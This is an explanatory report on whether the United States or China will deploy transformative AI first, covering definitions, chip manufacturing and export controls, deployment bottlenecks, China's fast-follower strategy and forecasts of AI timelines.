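# Whether the United States or China Will Deploy Transformative AI First

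## What deploying transformative AI first means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. No system has done this yet. The United States and China have the laboratories closest to building one, and analysts disagree about which country will be the first to use it on a large scale. That is a different question from which country will build it first, because a laboratory can demonstrate a new system on the chips it already has, while an economy that runs on the system needs millions of chips, the electricity to power them, and firms, ministries and armed forces that have learned to use it.

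Some people expect China to deploy transformative AI first, even if Americans invent it, because they think China is better at building and adopting things quickly. Others expect the United States to both invent and deploy it first, provided the invention comes soon, while the United States and its allies still make most of the world's advanced chips. A third group thinks being first matters little. People who hold these views often mean different things by "transformative" and "first", so the terms need to be defined before the evidence can be useful.

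### How large a change

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term on behalf of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. He defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that sets off "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which a system meets if it fits any one of three descriptions:

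- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, unaided, the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment worldwide or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It is itself a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition.

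Transformative AI is a broader term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. A system that sped up scientific research enormously but was poor at everything else could be transformative without being AGI. The term also implies a much larger change than its name suggests. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encounter the definition think of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, which is far smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

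Karnofsky's rough definition counts AI as transformative if it brings the transition about, so nobody could be certain that a system qualified until it was already in wide use. That would make invention hard to distinguish from deployment, which matters for a race. The second detailed description also includes a cost condition, so it would exclude a machine that did every office job but cost a thousand times as much as the workers. In this report, *invention* therefore means the first working demonstration of a system capable of such a transition, whatever it costs to run.

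### Three ways to be first

A country can be first to demonstrate a transformative AI system, first to run it at large scale, or first to show an effect that outsiders can see. These events can happen years apart, and a different country can be first in each.

Chipmaking shows how long a technology can take to go from first demonstration to commercial use. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced tools for printing chips. It had machines that worked in some sense from 2006, but according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, commercial production with them began only in 2019, 13 years later.

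Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread at the pace of earlier technologies, divide the interval more finely, into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion is the process of getting law firms to use the tool. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example from software, in which the product is a code editor and individuals are the early adopters, using it to make simple apps.

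*Deployment* here means running the system at a scale that changes a country's economy or military power, which is the second sense of "first". The third sense, a visible effect, is a poor test, though it sounds more rigorous, because the evidence can arrive so late that two countries could spend years arguing over whose statistics moved first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, notes that electricity produced no measurable gain in productivity for decades after its introduction.

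Military effects may come sooner than economic ones. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, claims that a government could field a new capability, such as autonomous targeting, within "weeks, not years". Anthropic campaigns for tighter export controls on China and has a commercial interest in the outcome, and armed forces rarely absorb new equipment that quickly. But software that finds weaknesses in computer networks needs no new factories and few users, so a country could plausibly be first to achieve military effects and second to achieve economic ones.

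### From the lithography machine to the working copy

The physical side of deployment begins in a fab, a factory that makes chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes the basic cycle. The fab takes a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across that will hold many chips, and coats it with a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light onto the wafer through a photomask, which works like a stencil. The fab then washes away part of the coating, etches the exposed material underneath, and starts again on the next layer. A finished wafer has been through hundreds of steps.

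The wavelength of the machine's light largely determines how fine a pattern it can print. The older machines at issue use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that immersion DUV uses the same light but puts a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to focus it more sharply. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and can print harder patterns in fewer steps. But they are complex, with more than 100,000 components each, according to AI Futures Project.

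Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing a node and name it in nanometres. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller one means a newer process that packs transistors more densely. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, began production at 7 nm in 2018 and has now reached 2 nm. Most of the accelerators (chips specialised for AI) that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD sold in 2024 and 2025 came from TSMC's 3 to 5 nm wafers, the category that Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks.

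A fab without EUV can still print finer features than its machines can in one exposure. It uses multipatterning, which prints some of a layer's lines in one exposure and adds more lines in the gaps with further exposures. Immersion DUV can reach the 7 nm node this way. But a layer that needs three exposures takes roughly three times the lithography work, which ties up the machines for longer. Multipatterning also lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because each exposure has to line up with the last. In a hypothetical process where a chip must survive 500 steps and each goes right 99.9% of the time, about 61% of chips work. Adding 200 steps of the same quality lowers that to about 50%.

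Working chips then go to packaging, where they are joined with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit of computing power ("H100-equivalents"), has a single processor with memory stacks mounted around it. Production therefore requires logic wafers, packaging capacity and memory at the same time. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, says that chip production grows only as fast as its most limiting input allows, and that in late 2025 this was perhaps memory. Such an input is usually called a *binding constraint*, meaning that more of the other inputs would not increase production.

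The country that uses AI chips may not be the one that makes them. TSMC does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan, but 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The United States would therefore depend on allied factories to deploy transformative AI, while China would depend on the chips it can make, buy or smuggle.

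Electricity can limit how many AI chips data centres run, and chips without a power supply sit unused in warehouses. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, so a million of them need about a gigawatt, excluding cooling. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand.

Deploying a system differs most sharply from inventing it in the need for inference, which means running copies of the trained model in data centres. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies used only a fraction of their computing power to train frontier models. A country could have enough chips to produce a system but far too few to run it for everybody.

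The immediate effect of inventing transformative AI would depend partly on how many copies could run. If each needed its own data centre, the month after the invention would look much like the month before. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* divides an estimate of the tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI's models process in a day by an estimate of the tokens a person gets through by reading, thinking and writing. In October 2025 that gave about 7 million "digital workers", though only for tasks that AI could already do. A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is based on memory and covers the whole world. The memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. The essay *Counting AGIs* quotes the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents"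 once AGI exists. These figures count different things, and none of them describes a transformative system, whose computing needs are unknown.

A system that was too expensive to deploy at first would probably become affordable. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year on five benchmarks. At that rate, a system that began a thousand times too expensive would become affordable in a little under three years. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so this is only a hint about how fast an invention might become deployable.

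The last step is adoption by organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that coding assistants spread widely among programmers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match doctors at diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into hospital routines and staff training, which have little to do with chips.

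### Acquisition lag and rollout time

Several authors have said that the country with the better model won't necessarily win. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that power comes from deploying AI throughout the economy rather than from frontier breakthroughs. Anthropic considers model capability the most important front but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by integrating them faster. Neither says how much faster the integration would have to be.

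This reference defines two quantities to compare when each country would deploy. The *acquisition lag* is the time between one country having a capable system and the other having an equivalent, whether through its own research, copying or theft. The *rollout time* is how long a country then takes to deploy it. If the United States invents the system in year 0, it deploys after its own rollout time, and China deploys after the lag plus the Chinese rollout time. So China deploys first only if its rollout time is shorter than the American one by more than the lag.

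The lag in the table is one year, which is longer than the lead of "at least several months" that Anthropic estimated for American models in May 2026. This lag and the other numbers in the table are invented.

| What binds | US rollout | Chinese rollout | US deploys in | China deploys in | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4 years | 6 years | year 4 | year 7 | United States, by 3 years |
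| Adoption | 8 years | 5 years | year 8 | year 6 | China, by 2 years |

The lag is the same in both rows, but the country that deploys first changes. In the first row, China would finish two years behind even if it stole the system instantly. In the second, the United States would have to keep the system to itself for three years just to tie. The disagreement over who deploys first is therefore largely about which constraint limits deployment. The lead in models gets most of the attention, but it decides the outcome only when China's rollout is shorter than the American one.

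The two countries may face different constraints. Suppose the United States needs four years to get enough chips and eight for its organisations to adopt the technology, while China needs seven and five, and that in each country both processes start now and run in parallel. China would then deploy in year 7, when it has enough chips, and the United States in year 8, when adoption is complete. If China's chips took just over a year longer, the United States would deploy first.

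A country's rollout time also depends on when it gets the system. The time is counted from that day, so data centres and power stations built beforehand shorten it, and a Chinese rollout that began in 2028 would draw on different fabs from one that began in 2038. The second of the three views is therefore conditional on the invention happening soon.

The system itself might also change the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports an argument, made by Aschenbrenner among others, that highly capable AI would get past the usual barriers to adoption because it could learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. If so, the years in the second row would shrink for both countries, and the main remaining constraints would be chips and electricity. The argument is hard to test on present systems because they lack the abilities it assumes. Hospitals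 and regulators would also still have to agree to accept the AI's help.

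## The case that China deploys first even if the US invents it

People who expect China to deploy transformative AI first usually accept that an American laboratory will invent it. They think the United States will be short of chips when that happens, and that China will use the delay to get an equivalent system and build what it needs to run it. In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

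1. China will have an equivalent system within a year or two of the invention, through its own research, copying or theft.
2. On the day of the invention, the world will have far too few chips to run the system everywhere it would be useful.
3. The United States and its allies cannot quickly make up the shortage, because EUV machines and fabs take years to add.
4. During those years, China will add chips, power stations and factories faster than the United States.
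5. The Chinese state and Chinese industry will put the system to physical work sooner, in factories, transport and weapons.

If all five premises hold, China can acquire transformative AI after the US and still deploy it first by rolling it out faster. But the premises come from different writers, some of whom draw other conclusions from them.

### A short lead and a long shortage

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern puts the American lead in reaching AGI at a year, or two at most. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible, and could borrow, steal or imitate the American system. Gwern wants supporters of a race to explain what they would gain by beating rivals who then catch up, but he doesn't conclude that China would win.

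One commenter on the online essay *China-AI forecasts* predicts that China would have AGI within about a year of an American laboratory, even without stealing the model. If China also lacked the key ideas, the commenter allows two to four years, but doubts that the ideas could stay secret that long. A comment in the same discussion explains how China could do this with far fewer chips. If the American training run used 5% of the country's AI computing power, and China had a tenth as much computing power in total, China could match the run by using half of its chips. Both figures are only illustrations, but they show why a tenfold advantage in computing power might give the US only a short lead in models. The essay itself argues that China is very unlikely to mount a serious challenge without stronger rule of law.

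It is harder to say how scarce chips would be. Epoch AI has made a rough estimate of how many agents the memory shipped through 2027 could run, and even its upper figure for frontier models is only about one agent for every twenty workers in the world. The shortage would be milder than that ratio suggests because an agent can work day and night, but many firms would probably have to wait.

They might wait a long time. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that ASML was making about 70 EUV machines a year and would make only a little over 100 a year by 2030 even if it expanded aggressively. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300, so a year's production adds roughly a quarter to the stock. A new fab takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than one, and Amazon has built some in as little as eight months.

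Money alone would not speed this up much. Dylan Patel estimates that $1.2 billion of EUV machines can make the chips for a $50 billion data centre, so the chip industry could easily pay more for them. But the parts are hard to make. Each machine needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors, and most come from the German firm Zeiss, where probably fewer than a thousand people do this work. Suppliers have been reluctant to expand because they remember earlier slumps. ASML also has to take each finished machine apart, fly it to the customer and rebuild it there, which takes many months. Every supplier might expand at once if transformative AI arrived, but the extra machines would probably still take years to start printing chips.

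### Building and adopting faster

A shortage that delays the United States helps China only if China can build faster in the meantime. There is good evidence that China can build power plants and factories faster. Since 2010 it has added an average of about 50 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, according to *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025). In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025), the analyst Liza Tobin called manufacturing China's key strategic advantage and warned that China could outproduce the United States in a long war.

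Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* comes closer to arguing that this will decide who benefits from AI. It reports that China installs 54% of the world's industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. It calls these and other Chinese strengths "the foundations of AI deployment at scale", and argues that denying China chips cannot offset them.

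Another reader of *China-AI forecasts* explains how a larger industrial base could outweigh a late start. Suppose AI lets robots and factories build more robots and factories, so that industrial capacity doubles every two and a half years. A country that began two years late would stay ahead if it started with more than about 1.7 times its rival's capacity, or about 1.3 times if it began one year late. By value, China now manufactures more than one and a half times as much as the United States, so the two would be close, at least if the factories of American allies aren't counted.

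The calculation depends on how much more work a better AI could get out of the same robots. One assumption behind this case is that even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might only double the work a robot can do. If it could multiply that work by a hundred, the country with the better AI could win with far fewer robots.

In the podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought ask whether authoritarian regimes could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. They divide the growth of an AI-run economy into three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines build more machines without human workers, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. The first phase would favour a country like China, which has many experienced factory workers and suppliers close together. Davidson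 and MacAskill raise a Chinese victory as a question and do not predict it.

The claim that China would also adopt AI sooner has more supporters, particularly for physical work. In a working paper summarised by Harvard Business School's AI Institute, Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen call the Chinese approach "diffusion-forward". They find that China has prioritised using AI in many parts of the physical economy, while the United States fixates on AGI. The policy writer Dean Ball thinks each country has chosen the strategy that suits it, because America is good at selling software through the cloud, while China has the advantage in embodied AI, which operates robots and other machines and depends on mass manufacturing and dense trade networks. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* goes further and argues that China has a clear path to full-scale automation while the West is badly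 placed.

All this suggests that China could put AI into machines quickly. It is much less clear whether Chinese firms and ministries adopt AI faster in general, and the government's AI Plus targets show only what it intends.

### The fast follower

A fast follower is a country that lets another invent a technology, then copies it and scales it up. The term was being applied to Chinese AI policy by November 2024, when Larks republished a thread by Gwern in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. The blogger Scott Alexander later gave a fuller account in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

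Alexander divides the race into computing power, models and applications. He estimates that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which was worth one to two years of progress in models. He says China plans to catch up in chip production, which it expects to take ten years, and meanwhile to use smuggled chips and stolen techniques to keep its models one or two years behind, rather than four or five. It would then use its weaker models more widely. He imagines an American GPT-7 answering questions in a data centre while a Chinese GPT-6 helps to run schools, optimise factories and pilot drones.

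Alexander reports this strategy but does not predict that it will work. He says his account comes mostly from personal conversations, so it is thin evidence of what Chinese leaders intend. He also says the strategy's greatest risk is that American models become superintelligent while Chinese ones are still a year or two away, in which case China's lead in robots and drones might no longer matter much.

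The strategy also does not by itself mean deploying transformative AI first. In the example, China uses GPT-6 more widely than the United States but does not deploy GPT-7 sooner. That would be enough if GPT-6 were already transformative. Otherwise, experience with GPT-6 would have to help China adopt GPT-7 faster, and it might, because schools and factories that had reorganised around GPT-6 might need less time to switch.

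The research firm Rhodium Group gives a similar description in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, based on its own analysis of the AI supply chain. It argues that American export controls have pushed China to compete on deployment. China offers cheap, near-frontier open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models, combined with China's strengths in wireless networks and device manufacturing, could make it the default supplier of AI for factories in developing countries.

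China could also slow American deployment. It controls much of the supply of the magnets and batteries that go into robots, drones and self-driving vehicles, and Rhodium thinks Beijing could use this to cut off their production elsewhere. But Rhodium also thinks China's success depends on computing power and on access to foreign markets, without which it couldn't fully use its factories. Chinese developers say a shortage of computing power limits them, and tighter American rules could hinder workarounds such as smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

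A more economic version of the argument holds that benefiting from AI matters more than controlling chip production. Chips are capital, and capital tends to go where it earns the most. If Chinese factories were free to automate and American hospitals were not, the factories would gain more from computing power and pay more for it, wherever the chips were made. Export controls, like a tax, would raise the price for Chinese users but could not stop the trade altogether. On this view, a government that wants to win should make AI easier to use at home.

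Controls don't have to stop every chip to be effective, though. If both countries had equally good models but one had ten times the computing power, that country could run ten times as many copies. A government can also restrict access to data centres, not just the sale of chips. Cheap Chinese electricity couldn't make up for much worse chips, because electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a data centre that draws a gigawatt all year uses about $700 million of electricity, while Dylan Patel puts the cost of building one at $50 billion.

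### What China has scaled up, and what it has not

Past technologies help show whether China can overtake the countries that invented them. China had 6% of global industrial production in 2000, according to United Nations figures cited in Asia Times, and now has the largest share of any country. Several of the industries behind that rise began in other countries.

Bell Labs in the United States demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. By 2022 China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in Japan in 1991, and by 2024 China was making more than three-quarters of the world's supply. Tesla and Nissan had brought modern electric cars to market by 2010, and in 2024 China built over 70% of the world's electric cars. Japan opened the first high-speed railway in 1964. China opened its first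 350 km/h line in 2008, had the world's longest high-speed network by 2012, and had about 48,000 km of high-speed line by the end of 2024, more than two-thirds of the world total.

China became the leading maker of solar cells half a century after their invention, and of lithium-ion batteries about two decades after theirs. High-speed rail is better evidence for a fast rollout, because China went from its first line to the world's longest network in about four years. Building it required land, concrete, steel and workers, which China had in abundance, and a state that could order the work to begin.

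China has done much worse with airliners. Its C919, a competitor to the most common Boeing and Airbus models, entered development in 2008 and carried its first commercial passengers in 2023. The plane's engines come from CFM International, a French-American joint venture, because China does not yet have its own engine ready. Boeing and Airbus still make nearly all of the world's large airliners.

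China has also struggled with advanced chips. Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) reports that China has invested over $150 billion in semiconductors since 2015. It has succeeded mostly in less valuable work such as assembly and packaging. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, remains about five years behind TSMC in making the most advanced processors, and Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment are even further behind.

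Complexity explains only part of the difference, since high-speed trains are complicated too. China's ability to buy the equipment and knowledge it needed also mattered. Chinese solar companies bought production machinery abroad, and in the 2000s foreign train makers agreed to share designs in return for orders. Manufacturers could then cut costs by making the same product repeatedly. They could also sell slightly inferior products, since a less efficient solar panel is still worth buying if it is cheap enough. But an airline cannot use an engine that regulators refuse to certify, however cheap it is. A data centre can use older chips, but it needs more of them, and more electricity, to do the same work.

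An article in American Affairs adds that global semiconductor supply chains and unusually complex tools have kept new toolmakers from gaining much of the market. Chinese fabs had to compete with the best in the world, so they were reluctant to rely on inferior Chinese tools until the American controls of October 2022 gave them a reason to try them. Chinese toolmakers have been getting into leading fabs faster since then, so the controls that hold back Chinese chipmaking today may help it become independent later.

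Deploying AI takes power stations, data centre buildings and robots, which are much like products that China has scaled up quickly. It also takes AI accelerators, which are more like jet engines, a product China has not scaled up quickly. China's record is therefore a good reason to expect it to build almost everything except chips faster than the US, but under this same argument chips will be the scarce input.

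### A shortage that affects China more

The main objection to this argument is that scarce EUV machines would slow the United States, but China has none for production. Export controls have kept every EUV machine out of the country since 2019, according to AI Futures Project. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip.

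China still depends on foreign immersion DUV machines to make its most advanced chips. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and that Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024. In March 2026, Dylan Patel said that all of China's 7 and 14 nm capacity used ASML's machines. If allied governments stopped the sales and servicing of these machines, even China's second-best method of making chips would become harder to expand.

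The United States would also begin with more chips. Most of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the country, and American companies could move some of those chips to the new system at once. They would not have enough for everybody, but they could serve the armed forces and the highest-paying users while they waited for more. Dylan Patel thinks China lacks the computing power to deploy AI on the scale that American companies are approaching. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the American lead in the largest AI computing clusters would last until at least 2031.

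Someone who expects China to deploy first could reply that chip supply will not be the main limit, because organisations will take longer to adopt the system than factories will take to make the chips. That may be true, but then the shortage of EUV machines would no longer explain why the United States was slow, and the case would rest mainly on faster Chinese adoption. Another reply is that China could manage with fewer chips if it ran smaller models in its factories and vehicles. Those models would have to be capable enough to transform an economy, and nobody yet knows how large such a model must be.

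A stronger reply is that China's chip shortage may not last. Dylan Patel expects Chinese companies to greatly increase chip production over the next five to ten years. He thinks China could overtake the United States and its allies in chips if AI takes longer to reach high capabilities than its developers expect and American investment in data centres earns a disappointing return. Dwarkesh Patel summed this up as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins". Dylan Patel agreed, but said he didn't know what counted as fast and that the United States could win without AGI.

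AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts an American victory but accepts that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, did not begin until the 2030s. It says China may be able to make significant numbers of its own chips early in that decade if sanctions enforcement remains mediocre. Strict enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could delay that until the late 2030s.

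## The case that the US does both, provided it happens soon

People who expect the United States to both invent and deploy transformative AI first think computing power will decide who does each. The United States has several times as much computing power as China, both for developing AI and for running it. The argument holds only if transformative AI arrives before China can make advanced chips in large numbers.

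### A fivefold advantage and a lead of months

AI Futures Project published *Why America Wins* in 2025 to defend *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Many readers thought the scenario underrated China by keeping it three to six months behind the United States through 2028.

The project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and all other countries 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. In 2025, Chinese companies were spending roughly a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips, and export controls made their computing power about 60% more expensive. These last two figures imply that China was adding less than a sixth as much computing power as the United States.

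A fivefold advantage in computing power may give the US only a few months' lead, because no single American company controls all of it and inventing a system depends on how much one project can use. Google, probably the richest in chips, had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, and OpenAI had 5–10%. In China, DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and puts two-thirds of them, or 10% of the world total, into one national effort. The leading American company has 15–20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much.

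A rough calculation shows why that might be worth only a few months. Suppose the leading project's computing power grows fourfold every year. A rival with half as much is where the leader was six months ago, one with two-thirds as much is about three and a half months behind, and one with a fifth as much is 14 months behind. Pooling could therefore save China most of a year in inventing the system. It wouldn't speed up deployment, though, because it adds no chips and takes existing ones from firms that could have used them.

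Many critics of the scenario thought China's researchers could make up for its shortage of chips. China has four times as many people as the United States and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project disagrees for three reasons. Ideas leak between laboratories through published papers and researchers who change jobs, so neither country can stay far ahead in algorithms. If there is a gap, the United States is probably ahead, partly because it attracts talented immigrants. And researchers need chips to test their ideas, so adding researchers brings diminishing returns.

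To illustrate the third reason, the project modelled what would happen if AI multiplied the research workforce by a thousand, with every new worker as good as the best humans, and found that progress would speed up only 25 times. The project concluded that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent "barely even registers". That seems too strong, because if returns diminish at a steady rate between the original workforce and one a thousand times larger, four times the talent would make research almost twice as fast. The real effect would probably be smaller, since the modelled workers were also better than ordinary researchers, but it might still shorten a small US lead by a month or two.

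These figures come from a 2025 forecast, some of which has held up. In August 2026 AI Futures Project still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power, though it was very unsure. It estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with about six in the scenario. But it had seen no sign that China was pooling its chips.

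So China has stayed close without pooling its chips, the step that the forecast relied on. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and *distillation* (training a model on the answers of a better one). If that is right, the US government and companies could widen the American lead by closing these routes, but the lead could also shrink if China began to pool its chips as well.

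### More chips, more workers

Even a short lead could be enough if the United States could run far more copies of its AI models. Lennart Heim, who then led research on computing power at RAND, made this argument in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025. He estimated that the United States had roughly ten times China's computing power and could therefore employ about ten times as many AI workers, in fields such as drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research. He expects the advantage to compound as these workers make the economy more productive. He also expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, but they were still behind in August 2026, which if anything helps his case.

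Ten times as many AI workers would produce less than ten times as much, because each country would use its first ones where they were most valuable. China might have enough for its armed forces and its most automated factories. The comparison also assumes that chips are what limits both countries. If American hospitals and law firms took a decade to find uses for AI, many of the extra workers would go unused.

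American companies already have some evidence that they can sell the output of more chips. In March 2026 Dylan Patel estimated that Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $20 billion a year, using chips and data centres that had cost their owners about $50 billion. He expected Anthropic and OpenAI to have about ten gigawatts of capacity each by the end of 2027. Revenue from today's models pays for the chips that will train and run the next ones, and he thought Chinese companies had built nothing on that scale. He also expected distillation to become harder, because American companies increasingly sell finished work and hide the reasoning that produced it.

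Anthropic's *2028* describes two scenarios, both of which assume that transformative AI has arrived by 2028. In the first, the United States has stopped most smuggling, restricted Chinese use of data centres abroad and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China cannot match the models released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. American firms and government agencies adopt AI quickly, and most of the world uses American systems.

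In the second scenario, American policymakers leave these routes open or loosen the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster across its economy and armed forces. It runs many of them at home on American chips it has bought under licence, smuggled or rented. That frees its own older chips for export, and Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres in poorer countries. The United States and its allies developed the technology first but have no security advantage.

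Both scenarios take place in the same year, but the second is close to the view that China deploys first. They differ in how well the United States protects its chips and models. Anthropic evidently doesn't think an early invention guarantees an American victory.

Anthropic supports its optimism with an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. On the rough calculation above, an elevenfold advantage would amount to a lead of about 21 months, which fits the first scenario, but only if China did not pool its chips. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs like religious doctrine and being unwilling to consider evidence against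 them. The company's commercial interest in tighter controls is another reason to treat the scenarios as advocacy.

### Why the date matters

Dwarkesh Patel's summary is that fast timelines favour the United States and long ones favour China. This depends on how long it takes to build a chip industry. Dylan Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to be making many of them. He thinks 2035 is too far away to forecast accurately.

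AI Futures Project thinks when China catches up depends on American policy. If the US keeps enforcing its export controls weakly, it expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, it thinks a strong lead could last until 2035 or beyond. It complained in 2025 that the agency that enforces the controls had a budget of only $200 million.

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that policy on where to make chips would matter little whether AI takes off soon or slowly. According to the post, if AI takes off before about 2028, new fabs will come too late to matter, because the existing ones have already determined who will have the chips. If AI takes off slowly, the winner will be whoever gets the most use out of AI.

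Erich Grunewald, who had co-written *How AI Chips Are Made*, replied that the effects of export controls arrive sooner than that. Within a year or two, a ban on selling AI chips can affect what a country trains and runs. A ban on selling chipmaking machines takes longer, but he thought the 2019 ban on EUV sales was visibly holding back SMIC by 2023. He estimated that decisions made in 2025 could start affecting Chinese AI in 2027 if they covered chips and around 2030 if they covered machines. He thought their effect on China's access to computing power could last well into the 2030s.

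The author accepted much of this and added a note to the post that export controls would probably matter after all. But a new ban on machines taking effect in 2030 won't help if the decisive events happen in 2029. The author also still expected Chinese investment to overwhelm Western chip production if AI takes off after 2035. Grunewald doubted even that, citing a forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, against a combined total of about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

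A delay could also hurt China. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China can probably gather enough chips to match American training clusters of 100,000, and perhaps eventually of up to a million. But it projects that by 2030 a single leading model could need several million chips, more than China could get from smuggling, stockpiles and limited domestic production. A later date therefore helps China only if its chip production grows faster than the computing power needed to train a leading model.

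Inventing transformative AI early also isn't enough if deployment is slow. If the United States invented it in 2028, a four-year deployment would finish in 2032, but an eight-year deployment would finish in 2036, by which time China might have been making its own advanced chips for several years. The American case therefore requires deployment to be fast too, or at least to be limited more by the supply of chips than by how quickly organisations adopt the technology.

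### How soon advanced AI might arrive

Few forecasters predict transformative AI directly. AI Futures Project predicts three milestones on the way to it. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough at AI research that the company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best humans at virtually every mental task and could automate all white-collar work.

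Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) moved the project's forecast dates much earlier, mainly because of new evidence from inside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the change went in the right direction but too far, in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

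The last column of the table uses AI Futures Project's dates for large-scale Chinese chip production: the early 2030s, or the late 2030s under strict enforcement.

| Forecast | Milestone | When | Before China makes its own chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 | Yes |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Transformative AI, or a "country of geniuses in a data center" | By 2028 | Yes |
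| AI Futures Project (Halstead), August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Probably, but a 20% chance of arriving after 2034 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Yes, if it arrives by then |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but probably something close by the end of 2028 | Yes |

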